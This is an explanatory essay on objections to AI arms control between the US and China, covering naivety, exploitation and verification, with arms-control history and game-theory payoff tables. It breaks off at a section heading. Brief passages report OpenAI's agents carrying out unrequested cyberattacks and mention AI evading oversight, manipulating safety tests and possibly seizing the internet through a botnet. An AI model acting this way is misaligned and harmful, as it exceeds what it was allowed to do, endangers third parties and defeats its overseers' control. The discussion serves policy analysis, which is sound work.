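# Objections to international AI cooperation: naivety, exploitation and verification

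## What the proposals ask for and what is said against them

International cooperation on AI means joint action by states to reduce its dangers. The disputes about it mainly concern frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, which a few companies build with very large computing resources. Most of that work happens in the United States and China, so most proposals address those two governments, which are also military rivals. Because AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, a proposal that the two states limit it together is a proposal for arms control. Arms control covers any agreed restraint between rivals on weapons or military technology, including limits, bans and rules of conduct.

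Critics raise three recurring objections to such proposals. They call them naive, because a rival will not agree to hold back. They warn that restraint lets the rival get ahead, or suspect that the rival wants it for that reason. They also say that nobody could check whether the other side was keeping its promise. These objections became front-page news in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress and cooperation with China. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead, and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook".

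### Degrees of cooperation

"Cooperation" can mean anything from a conversation between officials to a worldwide halt. The table lists the main possibilities from least to most demanding. "Compute", in the fifth row, means the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models.

| Measure | What each state does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Tells the other how it sees the risks and which safety methods it uses | Very little, since officials choose what to tell |
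| Warning of incidents | Reports accidents that could spread, or that the other might mistake for an attack | Some secrecy about its own failures |
| Common testing | Puts new models through agreed tests before release | Time, and some secrecy about what its models can do |
| Limits on particular uses | Renounces, for example, AI help with biological weapons | A military option, though perhaps one it does not want |
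| Limits on training or on the rate of progress | Caps the compute that goes into a model, or the speed at which AI may improve AI | Capabilities it could otherwise have had sooner |
| Full pause | Stops building more capable models | All further gains for as long as the pause lasts |

A state can exchange information, report incidents and run shared tests and still build whatever it likes, unless the parties also agree not to release models that fail a test. Limits on uses, training and progress, by contrast, require a state to give up something it could do.

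Many advocates of cooperation ask only for modest measures for now. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, granted that talks between such distrustful governments "might seem a fool's errand" and expected no treaty from the dialogue planned for September 2026. It wanted the two sides to share their worries about losing control of AI models and begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development. The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, recommended that the US government use the same dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance with a later agreement. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and describes inspectors who would identify the largest computing jobs and audit whether they serve research into stronger AI.

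### An open letter, an essay and a draft treaty

Three documents show how widely proposals for slowing AI differ. The least demanding is "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies. Pacing means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without halting development. The signers, more than 1,300 by the Institute for Progress's count, called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Anthropic endorsed the letter, and the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, lists Amodei and several of the company's other founders among the signers.

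Even this modest request leaves open what pacing would involve. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest that governments first define thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous, then give companies that cross one incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing models. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. One of their conditions for any measure is that it should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious laboratories and countries. Much of the opposition comes from the worry that pacing would do so.

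Amodei (2026) went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he thought this process could outrun human understanding and control. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

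His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access of the kind its employees have, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, because the law makes it difficult for competitors to coordinate.
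3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking the difficulty of checking seriously.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops. They would be able to check promises between American companies. But they would not show an American official what happens in a Chinese laboratory, so the third step is much harder than the other two.

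Amodei also argued that the second step, the slowdown among democracies, should be "limited by the lead" that their companies hold over authoritarian regimes, a position Shultz (2026) quotes and attacks in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Beyond that point, Amodei warns, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. If the lead is still around six months, democracies could gain that much time only with a longer lead or Chinese restraint.

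Amodei's essay calls for cooperation with China, but it also urges the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and against remote use of data centres abroad. He thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers replied that he wanted cooperation and containment at the same time.

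Amodei also outlined a series of possible agreements for the negotiations themselves. According to The Indian Express, it starts with narrow agreements to ban AI assistance for biological weapons and to test models before release for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend). A more ambitious agreement would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei thought a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be extremely difficult to check. His November 2026 sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, discussed principles for legislation.

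The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless development stops in time. Its draft treaty, written by Scher and colleagues in 2025, starts where Amodei's ladder ends. It calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to halt the advance towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The treaty would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The ban would immediately constrain developers. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so its developer could not repeat that run. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, and the parties would track AI chips and check what they are being used for.

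Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information through the verification process. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist. They still favour it because they consider the alternative, a race to superintelligence, more dangerous. They insist that the halt cover every country, because an American and Chinese halt without worldwide enforcement would last only until the next most advanced developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. According to Fudan University, Anthropic made a similar argument about companies in a June 2026 report, saying that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than an effectively verified pause by laboratories in several countries together.

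### The vocabulary of checking

Arms control uses four terms whose differences matter to the argument. *Monitoring* is gathering information about what another party does, with or without its help. *Verification* is using that information to judge whether the party is keeping an agreement. *Compliance* is conduct that fits the agreed terms. *Enforcement* is what the other parties do to stop or penalize a violation, for instance by imposing sanctions.

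A state can monitor a rival in two main ways. *National technical means* are its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools, which work without the rival's cooperation. *On-site inspection* is a visit to the rival's facilities with the rival's consent.

Suppose two states have agreed to cap the size of training runs, and one state's satellite photographs a large new data centre in the other. Taking the photograph is monitoring by national technical means. The photograph may show how much electricity the site can draw, but it cannot show what the chips are computing. Verification is the work of combining the photograph with other evidence to decide whether a forbidden run is under way. Analysts can wrongly conclude that a compliant state is cheating, or miss a real violation. Even a correct finding of a violation achieves little if the state that makes it has no means of enforcement.

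### Three different arguments

The naivety objection is about what rivals are willing to do.

1. A limit on frontier AI achieves its purpose only if the rival accepts it and holds back too.
2. A government that expects great military and economic power from AI will not willingly hold back.
3. So no useful limit is available, and a state that counts on one is deceiving itself.

Amodei himself thought in January 2026 that a slowdown was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed, as Puel (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. A LessWrong forum discussion, *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, reproduces the passage, in which he argues that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" and that no meaningful enforcement mechanism existed to stop them.

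The exploitation objection is about payoffs and motives.

1. A lead in frontier AI gives a state power over its rivals.
2. Restraint costs one side more of that power than the other, either because only one side really slows down or because the same limit affects them unequally.
3. The side that stands to gain therefore has a motive to propose restraint, or to encourage it in others, whatever it thinks about safety.
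4. So a state that stands to lose should refuse, and should distrust the proposal.

Both sides can make this argument. In the scenario *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a future American president wonders whether a deal is possible without Beijing "sneakily catching up". To China, the same deal may look like a way to make the current ranking permanent. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The first premise is also less obvious than it sounds. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that a lead matters only where a specific gap in capability changes what one country can do to the other.

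The verification objection is about knowledge.

1. A state should accept a costly limit only if it can find out in time whether the rival is keeping it.
2. AI development goes on inside data centres and laboratories, where outsiders cannot see what the computers are doing.
3. So a state could not find out in time, and should not accept the limit.

In public debate, critics usually make these arguments together. *Silly* (2026), a post on the personal blog A Plebe's Site, dismisses Amodei's hopes for an agreement. It argues that China means to replace the United States as the leading power, that nobody could enforce the agreement, and that violations would go unnoticed until China used the results, because AI work gives off no signal like that of a nuclear test. Each claim needs its own evidence, and each could be false while the others were true.

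Answering one of the three objections would not settle the other two. If Chinese leaders sincerely wanted a speed limit, the naivety objection would fail at its second premise. American officials would still have to ask whether the limit favoured China, and they would still be unable to see into Chinese data centres, where a laboratory or a ministry might cheat against the leaders' wishes. If verification were perfect, neither government would have to sign, and an agreement that both kept to the letter could still shift the balance, for example if the side that was behind caught up by copying while the leader stood still. If the terms were fair, a government might still turn down a bargain that would serve it, because it doubted the danger or because its generals wanted no limits, and a state that could not tell whether the other was complying would have little reason to rely on the agreement.

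The three objections reinforce one another. When compliance is poorly checked, a government that cheats is less likely to be caught and so stands to gain more, and a government that expects its rival to cheat is less willing to sign. Better verification therefore weakens all three objections, though it fully answers only the objection about verification itself.

The objections are also stronger against some measures than others. When Amodei told CBS News that the two countries could probably agree to ban AI from the production of biological weapons, he added that "even the Chinese don't want that", a remark that Shultz found condescending. If Amodei is right, neither government has much to gain by breaking the ban, so imperfect checking does less harm. The objections are stronger against a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which would require both governments to give up something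 they value highly. A government that cheated secretly could gain a decisive lead, and the cheating would take place inside a data centre.

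## Whether it is naive to expect agreement between rivals

American officials who rejected a slowdown in September 2026 argued mainly that China would not take part. The fullest case came from David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. According to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), he told Fox News that China had "already rejected" slowing the most advanced AI. He contrasted AI with the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, when the United States could check Soviet promises. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, adding that it would be foolish to "just hand the whole ball game to China". In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he predicted that if the United States paused, Chinese developers "will race ahead".

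TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* reports that on 13 September Trump said "who wins AI wins" and that critics were raising dangers that would never happen. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) quotes his post from the next day, which said the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium because "China will overlap us". Two days later, he repeated the point and added that AI companies can regulate themselves, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

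Neither Sacks nor Johnson objected to American companies slowing down by choice. Johnson said that would be fine, and Sacks, in a post reproduced in Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*, told OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead". Sacks also called China "very unlikely to join a global agreement" in that post. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because if the two leading American laboratories slowed alone, China would gain much the same ground as it would under a one-sided national limit. Both men also oppose new regulation for domestic reasons, so their statements are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept.

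### The general case against arms control with rivals

A more developed version of the argument comes from the debate about nuclear weapons. David Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, calls the hope of easing tensions through arms control noble but "naïve". Trachtenberg was a senior Pentagon official in Trump's first term and is now vice president of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute.

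His premise is that arms control can only work if both sides want stability. He argues that the United States does, because the existing world order suits it, but that China and Russia want to replace that order and are building up their forces to do so. He therefore expects them to refuse any limit that matters, and Americans who hope otherwise to delay modernising their own nuclear weapons. He cites as evidence China's bases in the South China Sea, its military exercises around Taiwan and its rapid nuclear expansion, along with Vladimir Putin's talk of an "irreconcilable struggle" over the world order.

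Trachtenberg's main historical example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against missiles. American officials believed that if both countries remained vulnerable, the Soviet Union would have less reason to build a large offensive force. Trachtenberg replies that the greatest Soviet build-up of weapons able to destroy American forces came after the treaty. He opposes turning talks with rivals into negotiations from which Americans expect results, though he does not oppose the talks themselves.

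The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) published another, longer paper on the subject in August. Its list of fallacies includes the beliefs that arms control by itself will improve political relations and that American inaction stops a rival's build-up.

Critics who call arms control naive may mean that the rival has hostile aims, that it will not agree to a limit, or that it will agree and then cheat. These claims need different evidence. A critic can reasonably argue that a rival will either refuse an agreement or cheat on it, as Trachtenberg does when he writes that agreements with adversaries are either impossible to conclude or unlikely to serve American interests. But most of his evidence concerns hostile aims, which do not by themselves show that a rival will refuse or cheat.

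### Whether hostile aims rule out agreement

The classic answer comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They accepted that the Soviet Union was an enemy but denied that this ruled out agreement, because the military relation between enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted in Michael Krepon, *Heroes of Arms Control*, Arms Control Wonk, 2019). Two hostile states can both want to avoid a war that neither intends, to spend less on preparing for war, and to limit the destruction if war comes. Schelling and Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies for these purposes.

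Their central example was surprise attack. Suppose each side has missiles that the other could destroy on the ground. In a crisis, even a government that wants peace has a reason to fire first, because it may lose its missiles if it waits. Its rival knows this and has the same reason. If both sides make their missiles harder to destroy, both are under less pressure to fire first, even though each would still like to see the other weakened. Each side needs to see that it is safer when the other is less afraid, but it doesn't have to like or believe the other.

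In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that hostile states almost always have important military interests in common, which he called the "fundamental postulate of arms control". Even committed cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could bargain over some things. Schelling and Halperin went further, saying that the superpowers had major reasons to cooperate on weapons themselves, where most people thought the conflict was sharpest. Jervis recalls that in the late 1950s this view could sound dangerously close to softness on communism, so the charge of naivety dates from the start of arms control theory.

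Schelling and Halperin argued that arms control should serve the same aims as military strategy. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, Thomas Schelling (2005) wrote that safeguards against surprise attack were compatible with a national military policy, "not a renunciation of it". On this view, a government signs an agreement because it makes the country safer than it would be if neither side were constrained.

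Trachtenberg's premise that both sides must want the same kind of stability is too strong, because states can sign the same treaty for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three purposes of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that governments have often pursued several at once. Its main case is the Nixon administration's negotiation of the ABM Treaty, which Trachtenberg uses as an example of Americans deceiving themselves. If Nixon's negotiators also sought advantage, the Soviet search for advantage does not show that only one side understood the bargain. The Soviet build-up after 1972 is evidence against the hope that the treaty would restrain offensive forces, although the timing does not show that the treaty caused the build-up.

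Jervis also explains when the postulate fails. If leaders believe that only superiority can keep them safe, whatever makes one side secure endangers the other, and arms control becomes "pointless or even dangerous". Trump expressed this kind of belief when he said that whoever wins AI wins. If he is right, and the warnings about losing control of AI are wrong, the United States and China have little in common to protect at the frontier. But if the race could end with both governments losing control of what they have built, they share an interest in preventing that, however much they dislike each other. Whether people think agreement is possible therefore depends partly on how dangerous they think the technology is.

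Governments have sometimes shown restraint even during war. Jervis notes that the main powers of the Second World War did not use poison gas against one another and at first limited the bombing of cities. He adds that one side or the other may have held back partly because it misjudged its interests.

### Gray's paradox

Trachtenberg relies on an objection that predicts rivals will fail to agree even if they share interests. The strategist Colin Gray set it out in *House of Cards* (1992) as the "Arms Control Paradox". The more strongly states are motivated to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. Sibylle Bauer summarizes the paradox by saying that arms control is impossible when needed and not necessary when possible. Trachtenberg observes that the United States could easily get a treaty with Britain or France but doesn't need one, while it would like to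 limit Chinese and Russian forces but cannot get the agreement it wants.

The paradox rests on the view that states arm because they have political quarrels, so a treaty that limits weapons leaves the cause untouched. While a quarrel is serious, each side wants its weapons too much to give them up. Once it is over, the weapons no longer matter much and a treaty only formalizes the existing peace.

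This argument has considerable historical support. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, by the American defence think tank CSBA, finds that Washington and Moscow could agree on reductions relatively easily once the Soviet collapse had removed their ideological antagonism. The later souring of relations helped to end what it calls the golden age of arms control. Jervis, who defends the theory of arms control, noted that unprecedented progress came just as the Soviet Union was liberalising under Mikhail Gorbachev, and concluded that changes inside the country had done more for arms control than clever proposals or new technology. He also thought that wars come mostly from political conflicts that arms control cannot address.

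The paradox is less convincing as a universal rule. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that states have signed agreements in bad times as well as good. Their main example from a tense period is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two governments had signed SALT I, an early agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972 during détente, which eased the Cold War but did not end it. Leonid Brezhnev still led the Soviet Union, and each country still planned for war with the other.

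The INF Treaty counts against the claim that serious agreements between enemies are impossible, but it supports the more modest claim that they become likelier as enmity starts to weaken. Gray's defenders can say that by 1987 Gorbachev was already changing Soviet policy, so the hostility that made the treaty necessary was fading. But American officials did not know that at the time. Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), describes a meeting in a Miami hotel in September 1987 at which Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. The United States signed the treaty even though the new Soviet government might have turned out to be as hostile as its predecessors.

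The other half of the paradox, that arms control is unnecessary when it is possible, is also doubtful. Egel and Vaynman cite the Vienna Document, a set of European military confidence-building measures from the end of the Cold War. It continued to provide a framework for reducing risks after relations with Russia had worsened. An agreement that states reach in calm conditions may therefore be useful if relations worsen later. It may also fail at that point, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, has since ended.

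Gray places states on a single scale from friendship to enmity. Schelling and Halperin looked at particular weapons and dangers, and two enemies can have a great deal in common on one of these and nothing on another. Gray's paradox is therefore a much weaker objection to a ban on AI help with biological weapons than to a limit on the pace of AI research.

### Whether China would refuse

Sacks was right that Beijing had not welcomed a slowdown. China's Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's essay by complaining of "fearmongering", and *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* reports that both presidents had rejected the idea. But the ministry was responding to the chief executive of a private company who also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. Its response is weaker evidence of how Beijing would treat a US government offer that also bound American companies.

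*China is scared of AI* (Kyle Chan, 2026) gives a better reason to expect China to refuse an agreement. American AI companies think recursive self-improvement may soon take off. Chinese companies, which have less computing power, think it is still far off, and Chinese policymakers seem to agree. The policymakers worry more about AI that spreads political dissent, harms children or makes users psychologically dependent. A government that sees no imminent crisis has little reason to accept a burdensome limit, especially while its companies are trying to speed up to close the gap. Chan's explanation does not depend on China wanting to overturn the world order. It also allows that China could change its mind if the danger seemed closer, and Chan sees limited signs that Beijing is beginning to take large-scale threats more seriously, starting with cybersecurity.

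Other Chinese commentators were partly open to talks. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence forum in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. A social media account linked to Chinese state media said that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. This condition does not rule out talks, though a government can also set conditions to avoid talks it does not want.

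Sacks had been more hopeful in May. Before an earlier meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, he said that some matters "may be in our common interest", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. Although he expected only limited results, he thought the two governments might agree on cybersecurity standards, since neither wants rogue actors to use AI models for dangerous purposes. He also cited an understanding that Joe Biden and Xi reached in late 2024 to keep AI away from nuclear weapons systems.

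The summit in late September confirmed that expectation. Its most concrete result was an agreed channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* ("How the two great powers will tame artificial intelligence"), an article from November 2026. But Delo notes that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, so officials may lack the information that the channel is supposed to carry. Bharath Reddy notes in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* that Trump wanted to leave AI development largely as it was and rejected calls for international cooperation in his speech to the United Nations. In the autumn of 2026, then, the prediction that both governments would refuse to limit the pace of AI was correct.

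### What makes rivals open to a bargain

In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2024) argues that both sides must be open in principle to a deal before it matters how to check one without exposing secrets, though experts often start with the second question. Weisiger did not think the nuclear powers were open to a deal.

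Following Schelling, Weisiger describes a trade-off. Both sides gain by avoiding damaging competition, but each wants the best terms it can get. When leaders do not feel the danger of having no agreement, they hold out. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 made that danger vivid during the Cold War, and nothing comparable has happened since. Leaders also fear looking eager. If Washington appears to want a deal badly, Beijing may ask for concessions on some other dispute, and vice versa. Weisiger suggests that China has treated the crisis hotline in this way, because refusing to answer it signals more resolve the more Americans stress its importance. Pressure from other states or international organisations can help a little, since neither rival then has to make the first move.

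Weisiger doubts that a frightening incident would lead the parties to negotiate. A crisis could just as easily teach one side that taking risks pays off, and it is unclear whether Cold War false alarms made governments noticeably keener on arms control. Events in 2026 give this doubt some support. Robert Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* ("How to slow the AI race"), a Greek translation of an essay for Foreign Affairs, finds that governments largely ignored the calls for treaties and slower progress that followed the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents.

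In Vaynman's account, openings for agreement come instead from uncertainty about the other side, particularly when domestic upheaval causes it. New leaders, unrest or a lost election can make foreign observers less sure that a government will behave as it did before. She uses this uncertainty to explain why enemies who could gain from restraint so rarely agree to it, and why some agreements include intrusive inspections while others rely on each state's own reports.

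This uncertainty can lead to an agreement in two ways. States that used to restrain themselves informally may begin to doubt each other and put that restraint in writing, with light monitoring. Vaynman calls this hedging. States that expected each other to cheat may begin to think they could be wrong and take a chance on an agreement with heavy monitoring. She calls this risking.

The second path is the one that matters for hostile powers. Suppose American officials are 90 per cent sure that a rival has strong incentives to cheat, so they sign nothing. Then a change of leadership reduces their confidence to 60 per cent. They still think the rival would probably cheat, but the chance that it would not has risen from 10 to 40 per cent. This greater uncertainty may make an agreement worth trying, even without trust, provided that inspections would catch a violation in time.

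Vaynman thinks that each side's doubts about the other's leadership probably helped to produce the INF Treaty. American officials wondered what the new leaders in Moscow wanted, and in late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in that year's midterm elections. Vaynman acknowledges that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce.

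Vaynman's argument does not refute Trachtenberg outright, because she assumes that states can gain from cooperation and says that her book does not enter the debate about whether they can. Not every scholar thinks that uncertainty helps. Amy J. Nelson argues that it makes agreements more necessary but extremely difficult, if not nearly impossible, to reach. Vaynman uses the term for doubt about whether a government still wants what it used to want, whereas Nelson also includes uncertainty from fast-moving technology and the private companies that develop it. AI brings plenty of uncertainty from technology and companies, and little in Vaynman's theory suggests that this would make a deal easier.

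### Agreement without trust

The remaining claim is that China would sign an agreement and then cheat. Trachtenberg cites repeated Soviet violations of arms control agreements and Russian violations of the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights. These violations happened, but all of his examples of cheating are Soviet or Russian. They show that a hostile state may break its word, but they don't show how often China does.

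Past violations do not show that agreements with cheats are worthless. Egel and Vaynman note that the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the ABM Treaty and broke the terms of SALT II, a later agreement on strategic weapons. Many Americans wanted to settle these violations before signing anything new, but the two governments negotiated the INF Treaty while the violations were outstanding. Egel and Vaynman argue that states need to judge that the other side sees benefits in the deal, but do not need to trust it to comply.

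Sacks's remark therefore contains two complaints, and the first, lack of trust, is the weaker. Arms control is normally negotiated between parties that distrust each other, and if distrust alone were enough to prevent agreement, it would have ruled out every agreement with the Soviet Union. It is decisive only when combined with the second complaint, that nobody could check compliance, which is the verification objection.

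In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) proposes an AI agreement between the two countries that is limited to preventing catastrophe. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, used to head Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing. She accepts that the two governments will not soon agree about surveillance, censorship or military AI. But she argues that neither gains from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, build their own successors, evade oversight or enable a biological or cyber disaster.

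Wagman would have the parties agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. These signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. If they showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards against it, the parties would slow or stop specified kinds of development before anyone reached that capability. She concedes that perfect verification is impossible. The aim would be to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement becomes the sensible choice.

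The conditional form has an advantage that bears on Chan's point about China, because a government that thinks self-improving AI is far away gives up little today by promising to brake when it comes near. But the same government may not accept American researchers' reading of the warning signs, and the parties would have to settle that disagreement before the agreement could work. Several of the signs also appear only inside laboratories, and Wagman's design makes trust unnecessary only to the extent that each side can see whether the other has reached the point where it promised to brake.

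### How rare agreements have been

Defenders of arms control concede that successes are uncommon. Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Even that figure overstates how often rivals reach agreements, because it includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and agreements between states on fairly good terms. Vaynman and the political scientist Andrew Coe attribute the rarity partly to the secrets that inspections can expose.

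People who favour engagement share this caution. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, says that the United States, Russia and China share an interest in avoiding the use and spread of nuclear weapons. It still says that opportunities for cooperation are likely to be "few and far between", and advises officials to make the most of any that arise. The 1961 article *The Future of Arms Control* acknowledged that strategists only dimly understood this kind of relation between potential enemies and could not easily predict which measures were most promising.

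A poor record is a stronger reason not to count on an agreement than not to seek one, since a rare success may be worth many failed attempts. Trachtenberg's most practical complaint is that hopes of arms control have delayed the modernisation of American nuclear forces. A government would make the same mistake if it neglected its defences against AI-enabled attacks because it expected a treaty, but it could avoid this by preparing for failure while it negotiated.

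Trager sees little hope at present that the US and China will accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI. He proposes a dedicated international body to set AI standards, modelled partly on the bodies that govern global finance, and considers this achievable in the near term.

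## When restraint lets a rival get ahead

A government that believes its rival would sign a limit on AI can still refuse to sign because it fears exploitation, the loss a party suffers when it holds back and the other does not. Johnson and Sacks had this loss in mind when they warned that China would race ahead.

The size of the loss depends partly on who is ahead and by how much. The 2026 newsletter *America First* notes that the case for coordinating with China presumes that China could overtake the United States if the United States slowed down alone. A country that is six months ahead and pauses for three months still leads by three months. Amodei uses the same reasoning when he limits the slowdown among democracies to the length of their lead. The objection is strongest when a slowdown would outlast the lead, or when a country depends on its lead for safety.

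Restraint may still be the better choice even if it could let a rival get ahead, because racing has drawbacks too. Scholars compare the two using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a well-known version of the objection in 2024. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because breakout, which means leaving or breaking an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond, would be too easy. He argued that if both governments took AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that falling months behind could be permanent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, quotes this passage and replies that people who argue this way have chosen the wrong game-theory model.

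They have in mind a game called the prisoner's dilemma. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the state's payoff and the second is its rival's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the state gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If the rival races, the state gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better by 1 in both cases, so the state should race even if it is certain that its rival will keep its word. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, although both would have preferred 3.

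A trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, differs in one payoff. Exploiting a restrained rival brings 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a state that rushes ahead alone may lose control of what it builds.

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **State races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The state now prefers to do whatever its rival does, whether that is holding back or racing. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, meaning that neither side can do better by changing course alone.

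A state that is unsure about its rival needs to estimate the probability, *p*, that the rival will hold back. Holding back itself then has an average payoff of 3*p*, while racing has an average payoff of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is at least as good when 3*p* ≥ *p* + 1, which means *p* must be at least 50 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing has the higher average payoff whatever the value of *p*.

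The fear of exploitation still matters in a trust dilemma. If a state would lose its independence by being exploited, so that its payoff is −3 instead of 0, restraint makes sense only if the rival is at least 80 per cent likely to show restraint too. The state still wants joint restraint most, but it needs much more assurance. It might get that from a costly signal, an act that an insincere rival would not find worthwhile, or from checking what the rival does.

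The LessWrong post gives a rule for telling which dilemma applies to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost every mental task. Suppose nothing changes if neither side builds it, and a side that builds it alone either wins a prize or loses control and brings disaster on everyone. Building alone is tempting only if the expected gain from winning exceeds the expected harm from disaster. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma once the chance of disaster passes 50 per cent. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold falls to 10 per cent.

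This rule includes the value of winning the race but not how bad losing would be, which affects only how much assurance a state needs. A reader of the post objected that some people may value winning very highly. For instance, a leader who expects superintelligence to abolish ageing may accept a considerable risk to get it.

### The security dilemma

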